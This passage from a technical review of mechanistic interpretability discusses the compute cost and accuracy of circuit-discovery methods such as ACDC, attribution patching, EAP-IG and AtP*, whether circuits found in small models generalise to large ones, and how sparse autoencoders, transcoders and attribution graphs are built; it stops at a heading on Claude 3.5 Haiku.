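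Testing smaller parts and separate token positions multiplies the number of tests again. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a 1,024-token prompt. Patching them one at a time would take 2.7 billion forward passes for a single pair of prompts.

Even that would miss components that matter only in combination, such as a head whose backup takes over when it is ablated. Wu and Barez point out that the effect of corrupting two edges together is not the sum of their separate effects. Llama-3.1 8B has about 557,000 pairs of components, which a well-funded group could test. But N components form 2ᴺ possible sets, so 30 components form more than a billion. Sun notes that finding the smallest circuit exactly is intractable, so every practical method approximates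 it. Mueller and colleagues describe greedy searches, which build up a set one component at a time and may not find the best set.

### Searching edge by edge

ACDC, the first widely used automated search, is greedy because it tests and cuts edges one at a time. It starts at the logits and works backwards through the components still connected to the output. Each decision depends on the edges already removed, so ACDC can detect some joint effects.

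Wu and Barez estimate that this kind of patching needs two forward passes per edge. They timed ACDC on a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large. The model has 774 million parameters and, by the counting method above, about 811,000 edges. The search took about five hours on an Nvidia A100 data-centre GPU. EAP and EAP-IG, which estimate the effects from gradients, each took less than ten seconds.

If ACDC's running time grew in proportion to edges and parameters, it would need about 100 hours for one prompt in Llama-3-8B. This estimate is probably too high, because a GPU handles large models more efficiently than small ones. But researchers normally average over hundreds of prompts, so ACDC would be too slow for routine use even if each prompt took much less time.

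### Estimating every effect from one gradient

*Attribution patching* replaces the separate runs with a calculation. Let M(a) be the metric, such as the logit difference, as a function of one activation a, and let a′ be the value of that activation on the counterfactual prompt. For a small change, the metric is approximately a straight line:

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

The left side is the true effect of the patch. On the right, ∇M(a) is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the metric changes as each coordinate of a changes. The estimate takes three passes for each pair of prompts:

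1. Run the model on the original prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and save every activation again.
3. Run backpropagation from the metric on the original prompt. This single backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the model.

Multiplying each difference by its gradient then gives an estimate for every part at once. Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for edges, multiplying the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input. The number of passes doesn't depend on the number of edges, so the search takes about 65 times as much compute on Llama-3-8B as on GPT-2 small, instead of 3,200 times.

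### Where the straight line fails

The estimate can be far too small if the metric is flat near the original activation and steep further away. This often happens with attention, because when only one key changes, a head's attention to that token follows a sigmoid curve, which is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the attention score, the input to this curve, is 6 on the original prompt and −6 on the counterfactual. The attention weight falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a change of −0.995. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the change is −12 × 0.0025 = −0.03, even though the head has almost completely stopped attending to the token.

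EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two prompts. In the example, the slopes at −3.6, −1.2, 1.2, 3.6 and 6 have an average of 0.082, which gives an estimate of −0.98. For an edge e, the score is

(e − e′) · (1/m) Σ ∇ₑM(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))

where e and e′ are the activations on the edge for the original and counterfactual prompts, z and z′ are the token vectors of those prompts, and the sum runs over k = 1, …, m. The method mixes the token vectors, runs the model on each mixture, and uses the resulting gradients for all edges. Its cost is proportional to the number of steps m, typically between 5 and 20, but still does not depend on the number of edges. The price of this shortcut is that every activation changes at each step, whereas patching changes only one.

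Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP*, corrects the attention error more directly. It recomputes the attention weights exactly for each changed query or key, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, it would multiply the true change in the attention weight, −0.995, by the gradient at that weight. For all queries and keys together, the extra computation is less than two forward passes.

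AtP* also deals with effects that cancel. Suppose a component raises the logit difference by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.8 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 4%, the two estimates cancel almost exactly, and the component seems irrelevant. AtP* therefore runs an additional backward pass for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and combines the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect breaks the cancellation. For Llama-3.1 8B, this adds 32 backward passes.

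Kramár and colleagues highlight three of the MLP neurons whose ranking improved most. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if cancellation had hidden them. The third had no direct effect, so its low ranking must have had another cause.

Li and Subramani used EAP-IG alongside relevance patching (RelP), which instead changes the rules for calculating the gradient. The two methods often produce different circuits, so a researcher can't treat them as interchangeable estimates of the same effects.

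### How large is the error?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error of attribution patching in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They patched components directly, took the five with the largest true effects, and calculated the average error of the estimates as a percentage of the range of true effects. They then added the next term of the approximation,

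½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the change in activation and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. This term corrects for the gradient changing as the activation moves from its original to its counterfactual value. A more expensive version divides the change into several steps and corrects each one. The table shows the remaining error for a selection of tasks.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
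|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, Greater-Than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2 9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The approximation's error depends more on the task than on the size of the model. On IOI, the error is about as large in Llama-3.1 8B as in GPT-2 small, so these results show no sign that the approximation gets worse as models grow. On factual recall, the error is large in every model, and the correction hardly reduces it. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction increased the error on IOI because the patch changed the activations too much for a single step.

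Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the network responds downstream of the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own nonlinearity, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Recomputing only the next step, as AtP* does for attention, should therefore leave much of the error. But Zhang and Wang left AtP* out of their comparison because it works with different parts of the model.

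Such errors can exclude a component from a circuit. On IOI in GPT-2 small, direct patching ranked head 11 of layer 4 seventh, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The correction moved it to 12th. For a circuit of 20 heads, attribution patching still recovered 95% of the correct heads, and the corrected estimates recovered all of them.

Better estimates take more compute, because each component needs its own second-order term and the work again grows with the number of components. For the models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, the one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task. Calculating integrated gradients separately for each head, which EAP-IG does not do, would have taken about 25 GPU-days.

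To save time, Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the components with a high *reliability score*, which is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the original estimate. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. But the score includes the second-order term, so computing it exactly for every component takes most of the computation needed for a one-step correction. The method should save more when only the flagged components receive the multi-step correction.

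### Cheap scores still need direct tests

Attribution patching is fast but unreliable, so Kramár and colleagues use it to decide which parts of the model to test first. They patch the highest-ranked parts directly to remove false positives. They also patch random groups of the remaining parts to put a statistical limit on the size of any effect the ranking missed. In their tests, this approach found the most important parts with far fewer forward passes than the other methods.

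Direct tests are also useful for choosing between whole circuits. Wu and Barez looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to one exam question, such as a multiple-choice question about astronomy. The edge scores are noisy because they can't be averaged over many questions. In Llama-3.2-1B, EAP-IG had to include about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the graph, before its circuits outperformed random ones. Using up to 1,000 steps did not help.

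They therefore had GPT-4o paraphrase each question nine times, found a circuit for each of the ten versions, ran all ten circuits on the original question, and kept the one that came closest to the full model. They scored circuits from 0 to 1, where 1 is an exact match and 0 means the circuit misses the model's result by at least as much as a corrupted prompt would. On general-knowledge exam questions, the best circuits with 5,000 edges (1.3% of the graph) scored about 0.6. EAP-IG alone needed about 200,000 edges to reach that score. On the astronomy questions, finding and testing each circuit took 132 seconds instead of about 10.

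Picking the best of ten circuits with the same question used to score them must inflate the result somewhat. But on the astronomy questions, the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until it had more than 50,000 edges, so selection alone can't account for the improvement. The method also worked in Llama-3-8B, although a circuit of 5,000 edges scored only 0.4 there.

Researchers sometimes return to exact patching. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied why seven language models with up to seven billion parameters make mistakes when closing brackets in code. After "print(str(str(454", for example, the model must produce three closing brackets. In preliminary tests, edge attribution patching, a faster approximation, did not produce reasonably faithful circuits, so they patched components directly. To limit the computation, they searched only the attention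 heads and kept all the MLP blocks in the circuit. The resulting circuits therefore can't show which MLP blocks matter. The researchers' one remark about preliminary tests doesn't show how often the approximation fails.

### Narrowing the search before patching

Discarding unpromising parts before the exact search begins can also save time. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) does this for path patching with a technique borrowed from pruning, which shrinks models by removing less important parts. Its method, accelerated path patching, gives each attention head two scores. One combines the size of the head's weights with its activations on the original prompts. The other uses the difference between its activations on the original and counterfactual prompts. The method then applies path patching to the heads that score well on either measure.

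The two measures detect different kinds of attention head. A head that always attends to the previous token does the same thing on both prompts, so only the first measure can detect it, even though the task may depend on that head. Heads that respond only to a particular pattern, such as a repeated name, score high on the second measure.

Pruning removed an average of 56% of the heads before the search. Path patching tests pairs of heads, so halving the number of heads removes more than half of the work. In GPT-2 Large and Qwen2.5-7B, the whole procedure took 4 to 15 times less computation than ordinary path patching, but the average performance of the circuits fell from 76% to 70% of the full model's. The loss was much greater for IOI in GPT-2 Large, where the accelerated search found fewer than half of the 193 heads that path patching had selected, and performance fell from 93% to 68%.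 Pruning can therefore discard heads that the search would have kept, and the number of pairs to test still grows with the square of the number of heads that remain.

### What it costs to learn an alignment

Distributed alignment search (DAS) requires the researcher to train a rotation for each candidate location, because it has no way to score every location in a single backward pass. Mueller and colleagues estimate that Boundless DAS needs a number of training runs proportional to the number of layers times the length of the prompt. With 32 layers and a prompt of 20 tokens, a complete search takes 640 runs for one variable. An algorithm with three variables would need 1,920 runs, and repeating each run with different random starting points would multiply that total.

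The rotation matrix is large but manageable. In a model whose activation vectors have 4,096 coordinates, such as Alpaca or Llama-3.1 8B, it has 4,096² ≈ 16.8 million entries, about 28 times as many as in GPT-2 small. At 32 bits per entry, it takes up 67 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for Llama's weights at 16 bits. If the researcher fixes the variable's subspace at one dimension, the search only has to learn one direction, which is 4,096 numbers. Most of the computation goes into running the network, because every training step needs a run on the source input, a patched run on the base input, and a backward pass from the output to the patched layer.

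Researchers therefore usually search only part of the model, as Dalton did when looking for the carry. They could use attribution scores, which measure whether a location affects the output, to choose where to train first, but a location can affect the output without representing the proposed variable.

Supervised searches like DAS also need a proposed algorithm and pairs of inputs that isolate one of its variables. Mueller and colleagues point out that a failed search doesn't show which part of the proposal was wrong. The researcher then has to devise another algorithm and run the training again. Sparse autoencoders don't need a proposed algorithm, but training one can take more than a day on an A100, even for a model with under a billion parameters.

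### Memory and access

Attribution methods save time partly by storing more. Scoring every edge requires the output of every component at every token position, on both prompts. In Llama-3.1 8B, each output is a vector of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 100 tokens takes about 0.9 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. A prompt of 1,000 tokens takes nearly 9 gigabytes, not counting the model's weights and the intermediate values needed for the backward pass. Processing the prompt layer by layer uses less memory but takes more time.

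A large model's weights alone may not fit on the available hardware. At 16 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte A100 can hold. To help with this, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service, hosts large open models and runs interventions that researchers submit through a software library called NNsight. Remote hosting helps only with models whose developers permit access to their activations, because researchers cannot patch activations through an interface that returns only text.

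### The human work

Researchers also have to design the counterfactual prompts. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) say in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* that this is why most circuit research deals with small, well-defined tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), changing one name changes the right answer and little else, but when a model recites a passage from its training data, there is no obvious word to change.

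Lasy and colleagues needed several steps to create suitable pairs of passages for GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model. They tested it on about 16 million Wikipedia excerpts and found 4,047 whose next 50 tokens it reproduced perfectly. They shortened the beginning of each passage until the model stopped reciting it, which located the point where the model's continuation departs from the memorised text. They then matched each shortened passage with a similar one that the model had not memorised, and used EAP-IG with five steps to find the circuits. Because the model was so small and the search was fast, most of the effort went into creating the pairs.

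Programs can generate and filter prompts, but the researcher still has to decide what the prompts should isolate, because that determines what the circuit explains. Wu and Barez compare two ways to change multiple-choice prompts, both easy to automate. Theirs replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and leaves the options unchanged, so the search finds edges that relate the question to the options. The *MIB* benchmark instead changes the option labels from letters to numbers, so the search mainly finds edges for matching labels.

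Interpreting the result takes more work. Rai and colleagues chose to study only the parts of the model that contribute directly to the final logits, partly because tracing a full mechanism is laborious. A circuit of 5,000 edges is a small fraction of Llama-3-8B's 1.6 million, but a person spending one minute on each edge would need more than 80 hours to look at them all once. Language models can write the descriptions instead, as they did for Franco and colleagues, but the descriptions don't always match what they describe.

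### Which costs remain

With gradients, ranking a model's parts for circuit discovery takes only three passes per pair of prompts. Patching the top 100 parts directly takes about 100 more, and testing every pair among them takes another 4,950, which is still feasible for a model with eight billion parameters. But a part that matters only in combination with others may have almost no effect by itself, so the ranking may leave it out of the top 100. Finding such combinations without a shortlist remains impractical. Alignment searches still need a separate training run for every candidate location, and faster computation doesn't help researchers choose which algorithm to propose or which counterfactual to use.

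## Does what is found in small models carry over to large ones?

Most published circuits come from models with at most eight billion parameters, and many come from GPT-2 small. A larger model might use the same algorithm with different attention heads, or it might use a different algorithm. If the algorithm is different, the explanations found in small models would no longer apply, but the methods used to find them might still work.

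### Circuit analysis at 70 billion parameters

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied circuit methods to Chinchilla, which has nearly 600 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. They chose the task of giving the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, which smaller versions of Chinchilla couldn't do. The questions came from MMLU, a large collection of four-option exam questions. The table shows accuracy when the model had to choose the letter of the answer and when it had to choose the text.

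| Model size | Letter | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing among four lettered options would give 25%, so the seven-billion-parameter model knows a few answers but can't match them to their letters. Only the largest model could do an artificial version of the task, which requires no knowledge, only picking the option that repeats a given word. Researchers therefore couldn't have found a circuit for this task in the smaller models.

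Lieberum and colleagues began with *logit attribution*, which takes much less compute than patching. Apart from a scaling factor, the logits are a sum of contributions from all the components, so one run gives the direct effect of every component on each letter. To isolate the choice between letters, they subtracted each component's average effect over the four letters. If a head adds 2.0 to the logit of the right letter, A, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 to the others, the average is 0.7 and its net effect on A is 1.3.

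Averaged over 128 prompts, 45 of Chinchilla's 5,200 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP blocks) accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect. Copying the outputs of all 45 from one prompt into a run on another recovered most of the model's performance on the first prompt's answer. But these components are at the end of the computation, so the experiment identifies which components output the answer without explaining how the model works it out. The researchers deliberately did not study how Chinchilla retrieves the knowledge needed to answer.

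Patching the 45 components one at a time gave less clear results. Lieberum and colleagues couldn't fully explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Head 18 of layer 24 had a much larger total effect than direct effect. It is a "content gatherer", which moves information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt, where later heads use it to find the answer's letter.

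### An explanation that fits only some labels

Those later heads, the *correct letter heads*, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. An attention head compares a query vector at one token with key vectors at others, and attends where they match. Lieberum and colleagues collected these vectors on 1,024 prompts, subtracted their averages, and found the directions in which they varied most. Three directions accounted for 65–80% of the variation in queries and keys. Restricting the heads to these directions did not reduce their effect on the answer.

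In the head with the largest direct effect, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the four corners of a tetrahedron. Three dimensions are expected, because four points span at most three once their average is subtracted. The directions could represent "second item in a list" or "the letter B", and the original prompts can't show which because the second item is always B.

The researchers therefore changed the prompts. Replacing the line breaks with other separators, or removing the introductory sentence, made no significant difference. With random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss (a measure of how little probability the model gives the right answer). The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions but were shorter. When the labels were numbers, Chinchilla itself did poorly, and the correct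 letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the heads use both a general feature for position in a list and a more specific one for the usual letters. They describe the heads' operation in six lines of pseudocode, but variable names such as "item_nums" are only approximately right. They can't use the code to predict what the heads would do with the labels 1, 2, C and D.

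The study succeeded in running the method on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only partly succeeded in finding an explanation that generalises. This was because, as with many small models, the original prompts were consistent with several explanations. It did find evidence of robustness, since largely the same components did the artificial task. The work was also laborious, and the researchers called for more automation.

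### The same algorithm in different heads

A direct test of whether circuits carry over needs models that differ mainly in size. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used the Pythia models, which come in several sizes trained on the same data, with 154 checkpoints for each size. They studied indirect object identification (IOI), Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement, and the choice of "he" or "she" to match a name. For each checkpoint, they used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

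The circuits come from models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers also tested the accuracy of the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models but did not search them for circuits, because that would have taken too much compute.

In Pythia-160M, individual heads changed roles during training while the model's performance stayed stable. One head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main head for promoting the next item in a sequence lost that role near the end of training, just as another head took it on.

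To find out whether the IOI algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues tested its three steps separately: detecting the repeated name, passing that signal to the name movers, and producing the answer. For each step, they ablated the heads expected to carry it out and divided the effect by that of ablating every component that could have contributed. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores stayed stable once the circuit had formed, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. At a score of 50%, other components still produce half the effect, so the test shows that the known algorithm persists but not that it is a complete explanation.

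The models differ in smaller ways. Pythia-160M doesn't use duplicate token heads, whereas the larger models do. In Pythia, heads like the negative name movers of GPT-2 small help, because they suppress the repeated name. Larger models also have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and the number of components.

These results support studying a small model to learn what to look for in a larger one. But even models with 70 million or 160 million parameters can learn most of these tasks, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. The Pythia models also share their architecture and training data, and agreement between model families is less certain. Franco and colleagues found that IOI circuits cluster by name order in GPT-2 small but by wording in Pythia-160M.

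### What counts as the same mechanism?

Whether a circuit carries over depends on what "the same" means. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models may correspond:

- Functional: components in both models do the same job.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they are in similar layers, counted from the start or as a share of the model's depth.
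- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configurational: they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott considers only functional agreement strictly necessary, but argues that the other kinds strengthen the case. By Trott's criteria, Tigges and colleagues' IOI results show functional and relational agreement, because the same types of head work together in the same order.

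He tested the developmental and positional kinds on "1-back" heads, which attend to the previous token. He compared nine versions of each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. The versions of each model had the same architecture and data but different random seeds, which set the starting weights, among other things. In all four sizes, 1-back attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. It developed slightly earlier and became stronger in larger models.

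The heads' positions varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest 1-back head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and positions agreed even less between models of different sizes. If retraining the same model can move a head, its location is a poor guide to where it would be in a model hundreds of times larger. Trott measured only where heads attend and did not intervene on them, so his results don't establish that the heads have the same causal role.

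### The models researchers usually compare

The *MIB* benchmark of Mueller and colleagues tests methods on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, which cover the usual range of sizes. It pairs a model with a task only if the model's accuracy on that task is at least 75%. Qwen meets this threshold on a simple multiple-choice task about colours, though it has a fourteenth of the parameters of the Chinchilla model that couldn't match answers to letters. Lieberum and colleagues had suspected that this ability appeared only at larger sizes because multiple-choice questions were rare in Chinchilla's training data, not because the task is hard for a small network.

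*MIB* summarises the curve of faithfulness against circuit size in two ways. CPR is the area under the curve, so circuits that outperform the model score higher. CMD is the average distance between the curve and 1, so lower is better and faithfulness above 1 counts as an error. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size would have a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5.

In the original comparison, EAP-IG was the best method overall for finding circuits. Distributed alignment search (DAS) was the best overall for locating variables, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons at this task. The CMD scores for EAP-IG circuits in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) do not consistently get worse as models get larger.

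| Task | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Questions about colours | – | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Science questions, easy | – | – | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Science questions, hard | – | – | – | 0.22 |

On IOI, the largest model has the best score, but on the multiple-choice tasks its circuits match it less closely than Gemma's circuits match Gemma. For comparison, circuits made of randomly chosen edges score about 0.7. The models come from four families, so the differences between them may not be due to size. The scores also compare circuits that contain the same share of each model's edges. One percent of the edges is about 325 in GPT-2 small and 16,000 in Llama, so circuits with equal scores aren't necessarily equally short explanations.

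In the shared task, other researchers tried to improve on these results. Three teams submitted circuits, and no method was best on both measures. One team averaged the scores of several search methods and had the best CPR on GPT-2 small and Qwen, the only models it covered. Another team discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. On Llama, its CMD was within 0.01 of EAP-IG's on IOI and arithmetic, but much worse on the questions about colours (0.45 against 0.14).

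A fourth team trained DAS with added non-linear functions. In Llama, this raised the best interchange intervention accuracy for the country a city is in from 64% to 79%, but the best score for the carry in addition stayed at 65%. Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear method may learn a variable the model doesn't have, which is the problem Sutter and colleagues described.

Later results have changed how methods rank on the benchmark, but the range of models tested is the same. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), relevance patching (RelP) had the best CMD on three of the five Llama tasks and the second best on the other two. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduced JuntaLearner, a search method that accounts for interactions between components, and compared it with MAttr on all twelve combinations of model and task. JuntaLearner's average CMD was about 0.24,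 against 0.92 for MAttr. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on whether the aim is to reproduce the model's behaviour or to find components that promote the right answer.

Other studies used models of similar sizes. *Weight Patching* (2026) used Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters to check whether its findings were consistent across scales. Wu and colleagues aligned a price-tagging algorithm with an Alpaca model that had 7 billion parameters.

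### Studies of models with 30 billion parameters or more

At least six studies from 2025 and 2026 apply circuit or alignment methods to language models with 30 billion parameters or more, not counting work on attribution graphs, which trace learned features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found their three mechanisms for entity binding in models with up to 72 billion parameters. De Varda and colleagues compared arithmetic circuits, and Tanyel and Ayvaz measured inflated DAS effects, both in models with up to 32 billion. The other three explain how models select items from a list, track what characters in a story believe, and choose the next step in a logical derivation.

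*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a Llama model with 70 billion parameters selects items from a list. The prompt gives a list and then asks for a certain kind of item, such as a fruit. The researchers found 79 attention heads, fewer than 2% of the total, whose query vectors at the end of the prompt represent what to look for. When they copied these queries from a prompt that asks for a fruit into one that asks for a vehicle, the model usually chose the fruit from the second prompt's list.

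They found the heads using questions about types of object, then tested the same heads on other kinds of question.

| What the question asks for | Expected item chosen after the swap |
|---|---|
| A type of object | 86% |
| A person with a given profession | 84% |
| A landmark in a given country | 58% |
| A person of a given nationality | 50% |
| A word that rhymes with another | 4% |

The swap also worked between languages, between different list formats, and with up to seven wrong items in the list. Ablating the 79 heads lowered accuracy on the original task to 22.5%, while ablating the same number of random heads left it at 99.6%. When the task was to count the matching items or check whether there were any, ablating the heads found for that task did much less harm, so the model has another way to do it.

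The success rate of the swap fell to nearly zero when the question came before the list. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that this order let the model mark matching items as it processed them. To test this, they gave one item the activations it would have had if it had matched the question, and gave every other item those of a non-match. The model selected the marked item when the question came first, even though that item matched neither of the questions involved in the patch, but the marks had little influence when the question came last.

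This explanation is more general than the one for Chinchilla's correct letter heads, since it holds for new categories and languages. But it has a limit that a test using only one prompt order would have missed. Word order also mattered for entity binding.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) includes the largest model of the six, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The task is to say what a character in a short story believes, and in one version the answer also depends on whether characters can see each other's actions. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct is right at least 88% of the time on both versions, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 72% on one and 31% on the other. As with Chinchilla, researchers had to study models that could do the task. Size isn't the only factor, though, because Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scores above 90% on both.

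### Circuits for steps of reasoning

In most circuit studies, the model gives its answer in one word, whereas many current models write out their reasoning first. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads behind individual steps of written reasoning. They used five models, from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-30B-A3B. (The last has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so running it costs less than its size suggests.)

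Each prompt contains facts, rules and worked examples. If A is a known fact and rule 4 derives D from A, the model can write a step that applies rule 4 to A and adds D to the known facts. The models were least certain when deciding which fact to use, whether to add another fact, or which rule to apply. For each kind of decision, Nguyen and colleagues changed a fact or a rule so that a different choice became correct, keeping the text the same length. They then patched each attention head at the token just before the decision.

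About 3% of the heads were enough for each decision (30 of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). On new problems, patching them restored nearly all of the logit difference for choosing facts and rules, and 60–85% of it for deciding whether to add another fact. The pattern was the same in all five models and in three prompt formats, two of them closer to ordinary language. Reading the facts and rules from the prompt involved heads in earlier layers and was spread over more of the model.

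Ablating the most important heads for all three decisions, again about 3% of the total, reduced the accuracy of individual steps to nearly zero. Accuracy also fell to around chance or below on two established sets of logic problems, although the models could still write steps in the right format. Ablating random heads had little effect. Ablating the important heads also noticeably reduced performance on MMLU, though less than on logic, so these heads are not specific to deduction. Zero ablation itself may also have caused some of the damage.

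The experiments explain one decision at a time. To locate the heads, Nguyen and colleagues gave the model the correct reasoning up to the decision they were studying, in steps that followed a template from the worked examples. They also left out the MLP blocks. When they looked for heads that follow the overall search strategy, such as exploring all nearby conclusions before going deeper, the effects were weaker and less consistent between models. None of the six studies explains how a model plans or corrects a long piece of free-form reasoning.

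## Do learned features make circuit tracing work on large models?

Attention heads and MLP blocks are coarse units, and a single block may contribute to many unrelated tasks. Neurons are smaller, but many respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. The main attempt to scale circuit tracing therefore replaces the model's units with learned features, each meant to stand for one concept, and traces how these features affect each other on a single prompt.

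### Three ways to learn features

A sparse autoencoder learns features from the activations at one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a given layer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define it with two equations:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector, f lists how active each feature is, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from those features. There are far more features than coordinates in x, but the function σ sets every feature below a learned threshold to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

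‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active features)

which rewards accurate reconstructions that use few features. For Gemma 3, a family of open Google models, McDougall and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 16,000 to a million features, and aimed for 10 to 150 active features per token.

Such features describe what the model represents at one place, but not how the model computed it. To connect a feature before an MLP block with one after it, a researcher has to trace the effect through the block's nonlinear function. A *transcoder* avoids this. It has the same two equations, but it learns to predict the block's output from the block's input. If the researcher replaces the blocks with transcoders and holds the attention weights fixed, one feature's direct effect on the input of another is linear, so a single number describes it.

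Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced graphs built from *cross-layer transcoders*, in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer's MLP block and of every later one. The predicted output at layer ℓ is a sum over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′ → ℓ) a(ℓ′)

where a(ℓ′) lists the feature activations at layer ℓ′. This shortens the paths a researcher has to follow, because models often amplify the same information in one layer after another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer version had Copenhagen features only in layer 1. But the shorter path can be misleading. The single-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, and if the original model does this too, the cross-layer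 graph hides it.

### Building an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* shows how features, input tokens and output logits affect each other on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, build and test it in six steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt, and hold its attention weights and normalisation factors fixed from then on.
2. Replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder's features. Wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from a block's true output, add the difference back as an *error node*. The result, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
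3. Calculate the direct effect of every token, active feature and error node on every later feature and on the logits. These effects are the edges of the graph.
4. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
5. Label the remaining features, and group those with similar roles by hand.
6. Suppress or activate groups of features in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

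The weight of an edge is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed connection strength. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2 from a Texas feature, 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 from a feature that promotes capitals, and 0.3 from an error node. Its total input is 2.1, of which the Texas feature supplies 57% and the error node 14%.

For pruning, these shares go into a matrix A, and multiplying them along a path gives the strength of that path. If the Austin feature supplies half of the input to the logit of "Austin", the Texas feature has an influence of 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.29 through it. Adding up all paths of every length gives the total influence of each node on each other node:

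B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

With the default settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### Results in Claude 3.5 Haiku

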